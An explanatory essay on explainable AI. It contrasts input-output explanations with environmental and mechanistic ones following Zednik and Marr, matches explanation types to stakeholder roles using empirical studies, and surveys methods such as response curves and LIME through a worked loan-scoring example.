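# Input-output and causal explanations of AI systems, and which stakeholders need which

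## Two kinds of explanation and where the distinction comes from

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems understandable to people. Some people want to know which outputs a system gives for which inputs, and how an output changes when an input changes. An input-output explanation answers this what-question. Others want to know why the system behaves as it does. An environmental explanation answers this why-question by identifying the features of the world outside the system that its behaviour follows. This kind of explanation is "causal" in one sense of the word, but researchers use the word in at least two other senses.

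The philosopher Carlos Zednik drew this distinction for AI in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), adapting it from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Some later authors cite the paper as 2021, the year it came out in print. Zednik argued that operators, who feed a system its inputs, mainly need the first kind of explanation, while the people who act on its outputs, live with its decisions or check it need the second.

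### One loan refusal, explained twice

A lender uses a simple scoring system that reads an applicant's postcode and returns a risk score of 0.7 for postcode A and 0.2 for any other postcode. The lender refuses any application that scores 0.5 or above. An applicant from postcode A applies for a loan, and the lender refuses it.

The input-output explanation of the refusal is that the form had postcode A, the system returns 0.7 for postcode A, and 0.7 is over the lender's limit. With any other postcode, the score would have been 0.2 and the lender would not have refused. The input-output explanation needs nothing more, because the postcode is the system's only input.

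The applicant has not learned why living in postcode A should count against anybody. Suppose the lender built the system from its records of past loans, and those records accurately show that 70 of every 100 borrowers from postcode A failed to repay, compared with 20 of every 100 elsewhere. The environmental explanation is then that the score reflects a real difference in repayment between postcode A and everywhere else.

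Suppose a second lender has an identical system and the same figures in its records. Its borrowers in postcode A repaid about as well as anyone, but the local branch recorded every late payment as a default and the other branches did not. The input-output explanation of a refusal is word for word the same at both lenders, but the environmental explanations differ. The first lender's score reflects how people repaid, while the second's reflects how a branch kept its records. Entering different postcodes into the system would not reveal this difference.

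### Opaque to whom?

Whether a system is opaque depends on the person, so even one that fits on a single line can be opaque to someone. Zednik starts from the definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for knowing or justifying the result. What counts as relevant also varies between agents. To accept a theorem, one reader may need a step in the proof that another finds too trivial to include.

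Humphreys defined a stronger kind of opacity for scientific simulations. A process is essentially opaque to an agent whose nature makes it impossible to know all of the process's relevant elements. Most large simulations are essentially opaque to people because the computation is too fast and too complex for anyone to follow. Zednik reads this impossibility as a practical one that depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce the opacity.

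For machine learning, Zednik works with the weaker, ordinary kind of opacity. He specifies that an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Voltages, numbers and reasons can all qualify, and he treats none of them as more real than the rest. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt this definition and add that opacity depends on a person's interests as well as their knowledge.

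So the loan system is opaque to an applicant who does not know that the postcode matters, even though the table is simple enough for a child to learn. It can also be opaque to the programmer who wrote the table, if they need to know why postcode A scores badly but don't. Zednik's own example is a more complex loan system, but the gaps in knowledge he describes are just as ordinary. A bank teller does not know that a date of birth is entered with the year first, and a back-office colleague does not know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. Neither would learn what they are missing by reading the model's parameters.

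### What Marr meant by "why"

Marr proposed in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires analysis at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how, including which representations the system uses and which steps turn input into output. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper (Marr, 1976), has four levels.

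Marr's simplest example is a supermarket cash register, which adds. He explains why it adds rather than multiplies by appealing to rules that everyone already accepts about bills. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item cancels its price. Addition obeys these rules, so it is the right thing for the machine to compute. The rules are about shopping, and one could trace every gear in the register without finding them.

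Marr's computational level asks what a system computes and why, but many of his readers have dropped the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, complain that most commentators deal only with the "what". Some writing about AI does the same. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the level as the desired transformation from inputs to outputs, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, equates it with the input-output mapping. Other work keeps the "why". Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, define the level as finding out which problem an agent solves and why it solves that one, and *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) also includes the question of why the computation is appropriate. Readers who see "computational-level explanation" in a document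 about an AI system therefore have to check which of the two explanations it gives.

McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that moving between Marr's levels mixes up two changes that can happen separately. One is a change of grain, from coarse parts to finer ones, and the other is a change of context, from a part considered alone to the part in its surroundings. A why-question about the loan system calls for the second change. The answer keeps the table at the same level of detail but also takes the borrowers into account.

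### A function in the system and a relation in the world

In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, Shagrir (2010) describes how a system's surroundings help explain its computation. In Shagrir's account, the "what" part of the theory specifies the function that the system computes. The "why" part explains why that function suits the task by showing that the relations among the system's internal states are similar to mathematical relations among the things those states stand for.

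The transition function, f, maps the system's input states to its output states. The environmental relation, f', is the relation in the world between the things that the inputs and outputs represent. A description of f answers the what-question. Answering the why-question requires describing f' and showing that f corresponds to it. For the loan system, f maps "postcode A" to 0.7 and every other postcode to 0.2. At the first lender, f' is the relation between where people live and how often they fail to repay.

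Bechtel and Shagrir work the idea through on a circuit in the brainstem that helps to control the eyes. The circuit receives signals that code how fast the eye is moving, and it produces signals that code where the eye should be. In between it performs mathematical integration: it adds up the velocity signal over time. That is the "what". The "why" comes from the eye itself, whose position is the integral of its velocity:

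position at time t = position at time 0 + ∫ velocity dt, taken from 0 to t.

An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second moves 10 degrees. A circuit that accumulates a signal representing that speed over the same half second ends up with a signal representing 10 more degrees. The signals are related by the same operation as the physical quantities, which is why the eye ends up in the right place. A circuit that multiplied or factorised its inputs would also compute something, but its result would not track the eye's position.

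The correspondence also helped researchers discover what the circuit computes. Electrode recordings had shown that it takes in velocity signals and puts out position signals. Researchers already knew how velocity and position relate in a moving eye, so they inferred that the circuit must integrate. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about this method, since the relevant facts about the environment are often far from obvious. The same caution applies to AI, since the reasons default rates differ between postcodes are much less obvious than the relation between velocity and position.

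A second case shows how much the explanation depends on facts about the world. The two eyes see slightly different images, and the visual system has to match points in one image with points in the other. With four dots in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, of which 4 are right. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the system looks for a pairing in which every dot has at most one partner and the shift between the images varies smoothly almost everywhere. This works because a point on a surface is in one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, imagine a world full of spiky objects. A visual system there could look for the same kind of pairing, but there would be no reason to expect the pairs to be right.

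The loan system is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the main employer in postcode A shut down during the years that the records cover and has since reopened. The table still returns 0.7, so f has not changed, but the relation that once explained that number no longer holds.

### Carrying the distinction over to AI

Zednik adopts almost all of Shagrir's scheme. Answering a what-question about a machine-learning system means specifying f. For a loan system, f gives the value of the risk variable for any combination of values of the input variables. Answering a why-question means interpreting those values as features of the environment, such as a person's actual income and the actual financial risk, and showing that f tracks a regularity among those features. The environment can be either the learning environment, which is the data from which the system learned its behaviour, or the setting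 in which people now use the system. These two environments differ in the case of the reopened employer, so anyone giving a careful environmental explanation has to specify which one they mean.

His definition also uses "why" for two different explanations. One tells the back-office worker that 0.794 stands for a high risk, which explains what the number means. The other tells the worker why this applicant counts as a high risk, and only the relation f' provides it. A person given only the first could reasonably complain that the second was missing.

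Zednik argues that we should often answer a why-question by looking at the environment in which the system learned its behaviour and now performs it, although the term "black box" suggests that we must look inside the system. This is plainly right for the two lenders, since their systems are identical inside and out and the difference lies in their loan books.

Input-output explanation can also work for far more complicated systems. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, report experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers predicted from that training task alone that such models would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text than a rare one, even on tasks where this should make no difference. They then asked GPT-4, a model from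 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The proposed reason is that people write "30" more often than "29". The percentages are for an old model, but they show how a fact about human writing can explain a model's strange behavior without anyone examining the model's internal workings.

Keller and Eisenmann point out that language models have many abilities and behaviours that researchers fail to predict from the training objective, the data and the architecture. Even an investigator with complete access to the environment could not tell from that access alone which of its many regularities a given system has picked up.

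The remaining questions come from Marr's other two levels, and answering them does require looking inside the system. A mechanistic explanation answers a how-question by describing the intermediate states and steps between input and output. Zednik imagines a loan system that combines its inputs into a category resembling "foolhardy" and scores people partly on that; describing this category and its effect on the score would be part of the answer to a how-question. A where-question is about the physical parts that carry out the steps. Both kinds of question matter most to creators, the people who build and maintain a system, because someone who knows an intermediate step can change it. Where-questions occasionally matter to others too, such as a person who wants to know in which country a company stores and processes their data.

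### Three senses of "causal"

Someone who asks for a "causal explanation" of an AI system may get any of three things.

An input-output explanation can also be causal. For example, it might report that changing the postcode on a form changes the AI system's score, so the postcode causes the score in the same sense that a switch causes a light to go on.

An environmental explanation is causal in the second sense, in which the world causes the system's behaviour. Past borrowers in postcode A did not repay, the lender recorded this, and the training process turned the records into a table with 0.7 in it. If the borrowers had repaid, the table would have been different.

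The third sense concerns the internal mechanism and is closest to Zednik's own use of the word. He writes of variables that "mediate causally between a system's inputs and outputs", meaning intermediate steps. Kästner and Crook argue that explanations of this kind get too little attention. Their best example is CLIP, a model that had learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image shows what fooled the model, but not why it relied on the label and ignored the fruit. The researchers learned more by looking inside the model, where they found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

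This is a fair warning against relying on highlighted inputs, but a weaker argument against looking for explanations in the model's environment. On the internet, a picture with a word in it probably often comes with a caption containing the same word, which would be a decent environmental explanation of the same mistake. The two explanations complement each other. The captions explain why reading labels was useful to the model, while the units explain how it reads them and help predict when it will do so again.

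An explanation in the second sense makes the causal claim that the world shaped the system, but the relation in the world that the system picked up need not be causal. Zednik describes f' as a "regularity or correlation", so a correlation is enough for his definition. He retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The network turned out to be sorting them by the weather, because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. "It follows the weather" is the correct answer to the why-question, even though the weather had nothing to do with whose tanks they were.

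The difference matters to the refused applicant. Living in postcode A does not necessarily make anyone less likely to repay. Perhaps incomes there are lower, and low income leads to missed payments. The applicant could then move across the street into the next postcode and get a score of 0.2 while being exactly as likely to repay as before. The environmental explanation of the score would be true throughout, but a reader who took its "because" to mean that postcode A causes default would be mistaken.

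### Does the system have to share a function with the world?

Everything so far assumes that a system suits its task when f corresponds to f'. The philosopher Aliya Rumana rejects this account of fit in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*. The version she criticizes, which she finds most often in Shagrir's and Bechtel's work, requires one mathematical description to be true of both the mechanism and the task. She proposes instead that a mechanism fits a task when its features satisfy certain constraints, the conditions that make it possible to do the task correctly more often than chance.

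Her first two complaints draw on Marr's theory of how the eye detects edges. On that theory, the retina blurs the image slightly and then finds the places where brightness changes most sharply. She says this describes one solution to the task of finding the edges of objects. Other methods also work, and engineers now tend to use a different one. Marr's method misses rounded edges and gives false detections in glare. Its advantage is that it takes little computation, which matters only to a system with limited resources. Since there are many solutions, suited to different limits, it is unclear what it means to require that a mechanism match "the" function of the task. Her third complaint is that, for some mechanisms, any mathematical description is arbitrary.

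She prefers to work with barn owls. In the experiments, an owl sits in total darkness, a loudspeaker plays a sound, and the owl turns its gaze to within one or two degrees of the source. She counts ten working parts in the mechanism that does this, while a crude device with two microphones and two motors would need only two kinds of part. She explains the difference by saying that the owl has to route the information through a motor-planning system that handles many demands at once and accepts only signals held in tiny clusters of cells. The information can be converted into and out of that format only gradually, which takes six parts on the way in and four on the way out. She calls this explanation speculative, and her case depends on its form rather than its truth. Some of the conditions it cites come from the task and would apply to anything performing it, while others come from the owl's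 own brain.

Marr's cash register is already an example of this. The rules about bills are constraints, and addition satisfies them. Adding the cubes of two prices and taking the cube root of the sum also satisfies all four rules.

The objection is weaker against Zednik than against the strict view, because he asks only for a "correspondence" and grants that it needs further explanation. Shagrir and Bechtel also allow for rough methods, which work as well as they do because they capture some real relation between a cue and an outcome. But if Rumana is right about brains, and if her point carries over to AI, environmental explanations need to include more.

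The explanation has to state the task separately from the system. If the task is to "give high scores to postcode A", the loan system does it perfectly. If the task is to distinguish people who will repay from those who won't, at a stated error rate, only repayment records can show whether the system succeeds.

Some of the reasons will also be facts about the system rather than the world. Income, savings and past debts may correlate with repayment at least as closely as postcode does, but the system uses postcode because that is its only input. An applicant who is told only that defaults are common in postcode A does not learn this, though it may be the reason most worth complaining about. A good match between f and f' also doesn't show that the lender had to use this system, since one that used incomes might satisfy the same constraints and refuse different people.

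The older account has one advantage, which is that it can explain failures. Rumana's explanations show how a mechanism can do its task well, but people often ask for an explanation because an AI system did the wrong thing. The network in the tank story does not fit its intended task at all. It behaves as it does because its f tracks a relation nobody meant it to track. For such cases f and f' remain the right tools, and "correspond" can sensibly be read as the modest claim that the system's outputs follow a particular feature of the world to a particular degree in the data at hand.

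## Finding out which question each stakeholder is asking

Someone who has to explain an AI system must first work out what the other person is asking, and the wording of the question often doesn't make this clear. A loan applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know which inputs mattered, why they should matter, or how to get the loan. Zednik starts with the person's role, then identifies the job that comes with it and what the person needs to know to do that job, which is what the explanation should provide.

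### Six roles around one loan system

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles people can have around a machine-learning system, and Zednik adopts all six. Creators build, train and maintain the system. Operators enter its inputs and receive its outputs. Executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are the people the decisions are about, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

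In their loan scenario, the lender's customer-facing staff are operators. They tell the applicant about the refusal, but they are only passing on a result that follows from a rule. The more senior staff are executors because they made the rule. In the postcode example, whoever set the limit at 0.5 is an executor. The applicant is the decision-subject and past applicants are data-subjects. The financial regulator and the ombudsman are examiners, although the paper lists them under a second "Executors" heading, apparently by mistake.

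The word "user" doesn't distinguish between these roles. When a website auctions its advertising space, the user who visits the site is only a decision-subject, because the site sends the visitor's data to the advertisers and displays the winning advert. In a route-planning app, the user enters the destination, picks a route and drives it, so one person is operator, executor and decision-subject. At a bank, the user in "explain the score to the user" could be the teller, the loan officer, or an applicant filling in the form online. Contracts and specifications that use the word should define which role it refers to.

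Some cases stay unclear even with better terms. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a system advises on medical treatment. The doctor answers to the authorities for the decision, but the patient makes the final choice.

### Zednik's assignment of questions to roles

Zednik gives each role the question that its job seems to require.

| Role | Person in the loan case | Knowledge the job requires | Question |
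|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the application | Which inputs to enter, in what format, and which output to pass on | What |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan | What level of risk the score stands for, and why this applicant has it | Why |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision | Why |
| Data-subject | Past applicant | Which of their personal data the system learned from | Why |
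| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system has learned to associate, say, a foreign birthplace with high risk | Why (but "how" in the conclusion of Zednik's preprint) |
| Creator | Software or hardware engineer | Which internal steps produce the output, and which parts carry them out | How and where |

He argues that operators, executors and creators could not do their work without the knowledge in the table. For decision-subjects and data-subjects, he appeals instead to European data protection law, whose "right to explanation" lawyers dispute, and to ownership. He says people own their data, but the company owns the structures and processes that handle it.

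The argument from work is convincing for the teller and the engineer, but the applicant is a harder case. Zednik's example answer to the applicant's why-question is that a low income may lead to a refusal. This answer refers to a feature of the world, the applicant's income, but it doesn't explain why the system should count low income against anyone. By itself it is closer to an input-output explanation in everyday words. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a loan applicant may want to know what to change to get a lower risk score, and for that the applicant needs to know f. They also imagine another decision-subject, a defendant who wants to challenge a bail decision as discriminatory. The defendant needs to know what the score reflects.

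In the body of the preprint, Zednik gives examiners why-questions, but in the conclusion he writes of "creators' and examiners' questions about how" and doesn't explain the change. Either assignment can be right, depending on the examination. A regulator who wants to know whether repayment really differs between postcodes has to look at loan records. One who suspects that a complex system infers people's birthplaces from other data may have to look at its internal states. Anyone citing Zednik on what auditors need should therefore check which passage they are relying on.

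Zednik acknowledges in a footnote that people in the same role differ in background knowledge, training and preferences, but sets those differences aside. His assignment is therefore best read as a set of defaults, and how good they are is an empirical question.

### What people ask when researchers ask them

An early attempt to collect the questions came from Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*. They interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know. As a prompt they used a "question bank", a list of questions that existing explanation techniques could answer. It had nine categories:

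- the training data;
- the output;
- the system's performance;
- how the whole model works;
- why it made a particular prediction;
- why it did not make a different one;
- what would happen if an input changed;
- what would have to change for a different result;
- what could change without affecting the result.

The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the question bank. The researchers dropped 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant and what other people had experienced with it.

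The designers reported why-questions for every product and often ranked them at the top. They mentioned only three questions about the effect of changing an input. These findings don't necessarily support Zednik, who assigns why-questions to most roles, because "why" has a different meaning in the question bank. The leading question in that category is why an instance received its prediction, and the usual way to answer it is to list the inputs that contributed most, which is an input-output explanation. We therefore can't infer from the count how many users wanted an environmental explanation.

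One designer remarked that supply-chain managers who see a prediction that a delivery will be late need to know why, because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but a phone call might solve a smaller problem. These managers are executors, and they need a fact about the world, as Zednik would expect.

The designers thought that people's questions depended on more than their role. People in quality-control roles asked about training data, for instance, but so did people just starting to use a system. Liao and colleagues grouped the designers' reasons into five factors: the motive for asking, the stage of use, the kind of algorithm or data, the decision at stake, and the type of user. The type of user includes a person's role, knowledge of AI, knowledge of the field and attitude to AI. This evidence is second-hand, because it comes from designers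 at one company rather than from users.

*Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from people with little knowledge of AI. In interviews, participants asked about two systems, one that predicted employment and one that monitored health, to decide whether to adopt them. Their questions covered each system's data, context, use and specifications, and depended partly on the risks and benefits they already saw in it. Affected people's interests extend beyond the reasons for one result. However, the task put participants in the position of someone choosing a system, and a person who has just received a refusal may ask different questions.

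Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked what people would do with information about an AI system. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers, for 72 minutes on average. Each participant worked through a mock screen from an AI system that recommended drug doses or placed students in courses. The researchers sorted the answers into 12 categories of information and linked these to 60 actions. Some were actions in the software, such as opening a patient's record, and others were outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. Participants also described how the information would change their views. When asked what they would do after learning which variables the model used, one doctor said they would probably trust it more.

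All 14 participants were both operators and executors, so the study can't show that questions differ between roles, but it does show how much they can vary within one. Participants also didn't distinguish between the algorithm, its explanations and the rest of the interface, so an interviewer can't expect them to ask for "the transition function" or anything like it. It is more useful to ask them what they would do next.

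The explanations people need also depend on the system. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), 13 people read six step-by-step descriptions of someone using each of two applications, and marked the steps at which they would need an explanation. Two researchers identified 153 needs in the participants' notes. The number and types of need differed substantially between the two applications. Every participant read about both, so differences between participants can't account for this.

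*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of whether needs differ by group. It surveyed 400 people: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on or advise on AI policy. Participants first imagined a low-stakes search for information and picked the three features they would find most useful from a list. All three groups favoured sources, an explanation and an indication of the system's confidence. Only the preference for sources differed significantly between groups, chosen by 72% of ordinary users, 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders.

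Each group then got a higher-stakes task of its own. The users asked a health question, and the share who wanted to know the limits of what the system should be used for rose from 12% to 44%. The builders chose between AI models for a product, and the share picking at least one "governance" feature, such as independent audits or information about training data, rose from 56% to 77%. The policymakers checked a chatbot's answer for a policy briefing, and their choices changed little from the first task.

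What people were doing seems to have mattered more than their profession. In that scenario, the builders were choosing a system to adopt rather than building one, and they asked for information that would help them choose. The policymakers were in the same position as anyone reading a chatbot's answer. This is a problem for sorting explanations by job title, but less of a problem for Tomsett's roles, because they depend on what a person does with a particular system.

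The survey also found that builders were significantly more likely than ordinary users to say that understanding how a tool works matters most to them, which fits Zednik's table. But each group saw only its own high-stakes task, so the difference may come from the task rather than the group. The list of features also doesn't separate Zednik's questions, since a "plain-language explanation" could be about f, f' or the mechanism.

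So a stakeholder's role only loosely predicts which questions they ask. There is some support for assigning how-questions to creators and for giving executors facts about the world. None of these studies separated an applicant's wish to know which inputs counted from a wish to know why those inputs should count, and Zednik's treatment of decision-subjects depends on that distinction.

### Values, aims and people with two roles

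Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that Zednik's framework covers only what people need to know and leaves out the values by which they judge an explanation. Her example is Nora, a capable job candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose the system counted her gender against her. "Because she is a woman" would be a true explanation that Nora could understand, but she would be right not to accept it as a good one. Or suppose her society values the ability to overcome hardship, which Nora has shown but which nobody can infer from the four things the system measures. An account of how those four things led to the rejection would leave out the decision to represent her by them, which is what she most wants to dispute.

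Kasirzadeh adds explanations of the system's design to the usual ones about input features. The design explanations cover the mathematical choices behind the system, the choice of what to measure, and the training data. Kasirzadeh argues that people should judge these explanations by social and ethical values as well as by what they teach.

Part of this fits into Zednik's scheme, because a good environmental explanation covers the training data and the lender's choice to measure only the postcode. But whether a lender ought to judge people by postcode is a different kind of question. A regulator could learn that the repayment figures for postcode A are accurate and still think the practice unjust. The explanation supplies facts for that judgement, but the regulator also needs a standard for judging them, which has to come from somewhere else.

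Kasirzadeh also complains that the six roles exclude ethicists, policymakers and social scientists. An ethicist who investigates one lender's system can count as an examiner, but a policymaker drafting rules for all lenders fits the roles less well, because Tomsett and colleagues define them around a single system.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from people's aims, which they call "desiderata". They sort stakeholders into users, developers, affected parties, regulators and "deployers", such as a hospital manager who decides to introduce a diagnosis system. They stress that one person can belong to several classes and that members of the same class can want different things, as novice and expert developers do. In their model, an explanation technique provides information that improves someone's understanding,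 and the explanation succeeds if that understanding helps to satisfy an aim.

They also distinguish wanting a system to be fair from wanting to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can help directly with the second but often not with the first. For example, an excellent explanation may leave a refused applicant certain that the system is unfair, without making it any fairer.

Zednik could reply that a role usually comes with an aim, so asking about the role is a quick way to find the aim. This works for a teller, whose job is narrow, but badly for an applicant, who may want the money, an apology or just to know. Aims are the better starting point in principle, but the published lists of them are no better tested than the roles. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that connect explanations with aims, and most of these assert the connection without testing it.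 Where a publication didn't say whose aim it was, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a stakeholder themselves, using what they call "mostly common-sense" mappings.

Another objection, from Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, is that role-based schemes, including Tomsett's, mix up what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same detail about individual features as an engineer, without having the engineer's training. A doctor and a patient can both be executors and still need different explanations. Suresh and colleagues describe a person's knowledge separately from their goals, and they count lived experience as knowledge. A loan officer who grew up in postcode A may know that the main employer there closed for two years, something the engineer who built the system doesn't know. This knowledge affects how much an explanation has to spell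 out, but not whether the officer needs to know about f or f'.

One person can also hold two roles. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) gives the example of a developer who acts as a validator during an audit of a model. Such a person needs to know how the loan system works when repairing it, but validating it requires knowing whether its scores track actual repayment, which they can't learn from the table, even if they know all of it by heart. They may settle for the explanation they already have, so it is safer to treat the two tasks as separate requests, even if both answers go to the same person.

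### A procedure for choosing

An explanation that answers the wrong question can do more harm than leaving the stakeholder's question unanswered. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people three input-output explanations of a decision about raising a credit card limit, and asked them for information that some of the explanations did not contain. Participants generally read the explanations correctly when the information was there, but when it was missing, they often invented assumptions that produced an answer, without noticing. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or from a chatbot, did not reliably correct these assumptions.

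In a second study, with 316 people, a chatbot pointed out what the current explanation could not show, then supplied one that could. People became significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The study did not test environmental questions, but an applicant who learns only that the postcode mattered could easily invent a reason.

The following steps combine the roles with what the studies suggest.

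1. **Write down what the person has to do next with this system.** The role is a first guess at this, and a job title is a worse one. If there are two tasks, start two lists.
2. **Ask the person about a real case.** Let them ask their own questions before showing them a list. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, report that adding a list of categories after an open first round brought out more needs, and more varied ones. They also warn that people tend to say yes when someone asks whether they want an explanation, so a yes is weak evidence. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, go on to use the questions for choosing the technique, designing the explanation and evaluating it.
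3. **Imagine the person at each of the two lenders.** Their systems are identical, but only the first one's records reflect how people really repaid. If the person would do the same thing at both, an input-output explanation is enough. If they would act differently, they need an environmental one. If they would act differently only on learning that the two systems worked differently inside, they need a mechanistic one.
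4. **Specify the explanation.** Obaidi and colleagues recommend stating who needs it, in what context, in what form, in how much detail, and how to check that it works. Add what it leaves unanswered, so that the reader doesn't fill the gap.

Suppose an applicant from postcode A is moving to another postcode next month and wants to know whether to apply again. An input-output explanation in the refusal letter is enough, if the letter also says that it doesn't explain why postcode A scores badly. Zednik's table assigns this person a why-question, but the score at the new address will be 0.2 at either lender, so the sensible decision is the same for both. To check the explanation, the lender can ask a few applicants what score they would expect at another address.

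A loan officer at the same lender, who can overrule refusals, has an application from someone in postcode A with a steady income. If the lender's records are sound, the officer has to ask whether this applicant differs from the neighbours who defaulted. If the records reflect only a branch's bookkeeping, the high score is no reason to refuse. The officer therefore needs an environmental explanation that includes the repayment figures, the years they cover and how each branch records a default. A suitable check is whether the officer, on learning that a branch recorded late payments as defaults, can identify which refusals to review.

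If the applicant who is moving also wants to dispute the original refusal, that is a second request. For that, the applicant would need much the same information as the loan officer, because an objection that the records are wrong would succeed only at the second lender.

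## Describing how outputs depend on inputs

The loan system has one input, so one line describes everything it does. Most systems have many more inputs, and nobody could read a full table of their transition function. Whoever writes the explanation has to pick a part of the function, or a simplification of it, that covers what the reader needs to know for their next action.

Several methods can describe how outputs depend on inputs, some in much more detail than others. More detail isn't always better. A bank teller has no use for a relevance score on every input field, and the more detailed methods rest on assumptions that are hard to see in the result.

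### Specifications and response curves

The least detailed explanation lists the inputs, their formats and what the output means. For the loan system, it would specify that the teller should enter the postcode of the applicant's current address. It would also include that the system returns a number from 0 to 1, where higher means riskier, and that the lender refuses loans at 0.5 or above. It should also cover what happens when someone leaves the postcode field blank.

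Readers can misinterpret a feature's contribution if they don't know the scale of the output. Many credit models compute log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, and convert them to a probability for display. A 70% chance of default corresponds to log odds of about 0.85. Adding 0.5 to the log odds raises the chance to about 79%, but someone who reads "postcode adds 0.5" as a probability will think it adds 50 percentage points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the exact output near the top of the things to report with any feature attribution.

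A response curve shows how the output changes as one input varies and the rest of the application stays the same. For the postcode, the curve has only two points, 0.7 and 0.2. For income, it might fall steadily up to a certain income and then go flat, which would be useful for an applicant just below that income to know. Anyone who can submit test applications can draw a response curve without seeing inside the system.

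One person's curve may be wrong for someone else. Suppose another lender's system gives a score of 1 to applicants who live in postcode A and have missed a payment, and 0 to everyone else. Moving into postcode A raises the score from 0 to 1 for a person who has missed a payment, but has no effect for anyone else. Analysts often average such curves over many people to produce a partial dependence plot. If a fifth of applicants have missed a payment, the averaged curve rises from 0 to 0.2, although no applicant's score changes by that amount. It is safer to draw several individual curves before averaging.

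Changing one input alone can also create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem by changing the input only slightly, for applicants whose real values are already close to the point in question, and adding up the resulting changes in output.

### A simple formula that holds near one case

With hundreds of inputs, nobody will read hundreds of curves. One alternative is to replace the function with a simple formula that is roughly right for cases like this one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It works on any system that the analyst can run, in four steps:

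1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be on or off, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Switch off random parts to make thousands of variants, and run the system on each.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few parts in it to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

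Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the original case, z is a variant of it, and z′ lists which parts of z are on. The squared term measures the gap between the system's output and the simple model's. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how far from x still counts as near.

The choice of σ can change the answer. Take an applicant to the second lender who lives in postcode A and has missed a payment. There are four variants: both facts on, only one on (two ways), and both off. The system returns 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is −0.25 + 0.5 × postcode + 0.5 × missed payment, which gives this applicant 0.75 instead of the real score of 1. If σ is small enough that the variant with both facts off counts for almost nothing, the formula approaches −1 + postcode + missed payment. This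 formula is right for the applicant and the two nearest variants, but it gives −1 for the fourth, where the system returns 0. Each fact is therefore worth 0.5 or 1 depending on σ, a setting that few readers of the explanation will see.

Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that there may be no linear formula that fits if the system is very non-linear even near the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the variants and showing it to the user. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of image patches can't explain why, because the colour is in every patch.

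In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME's input-output explanation showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers then found an environmental explanation by counting words in the training data: "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

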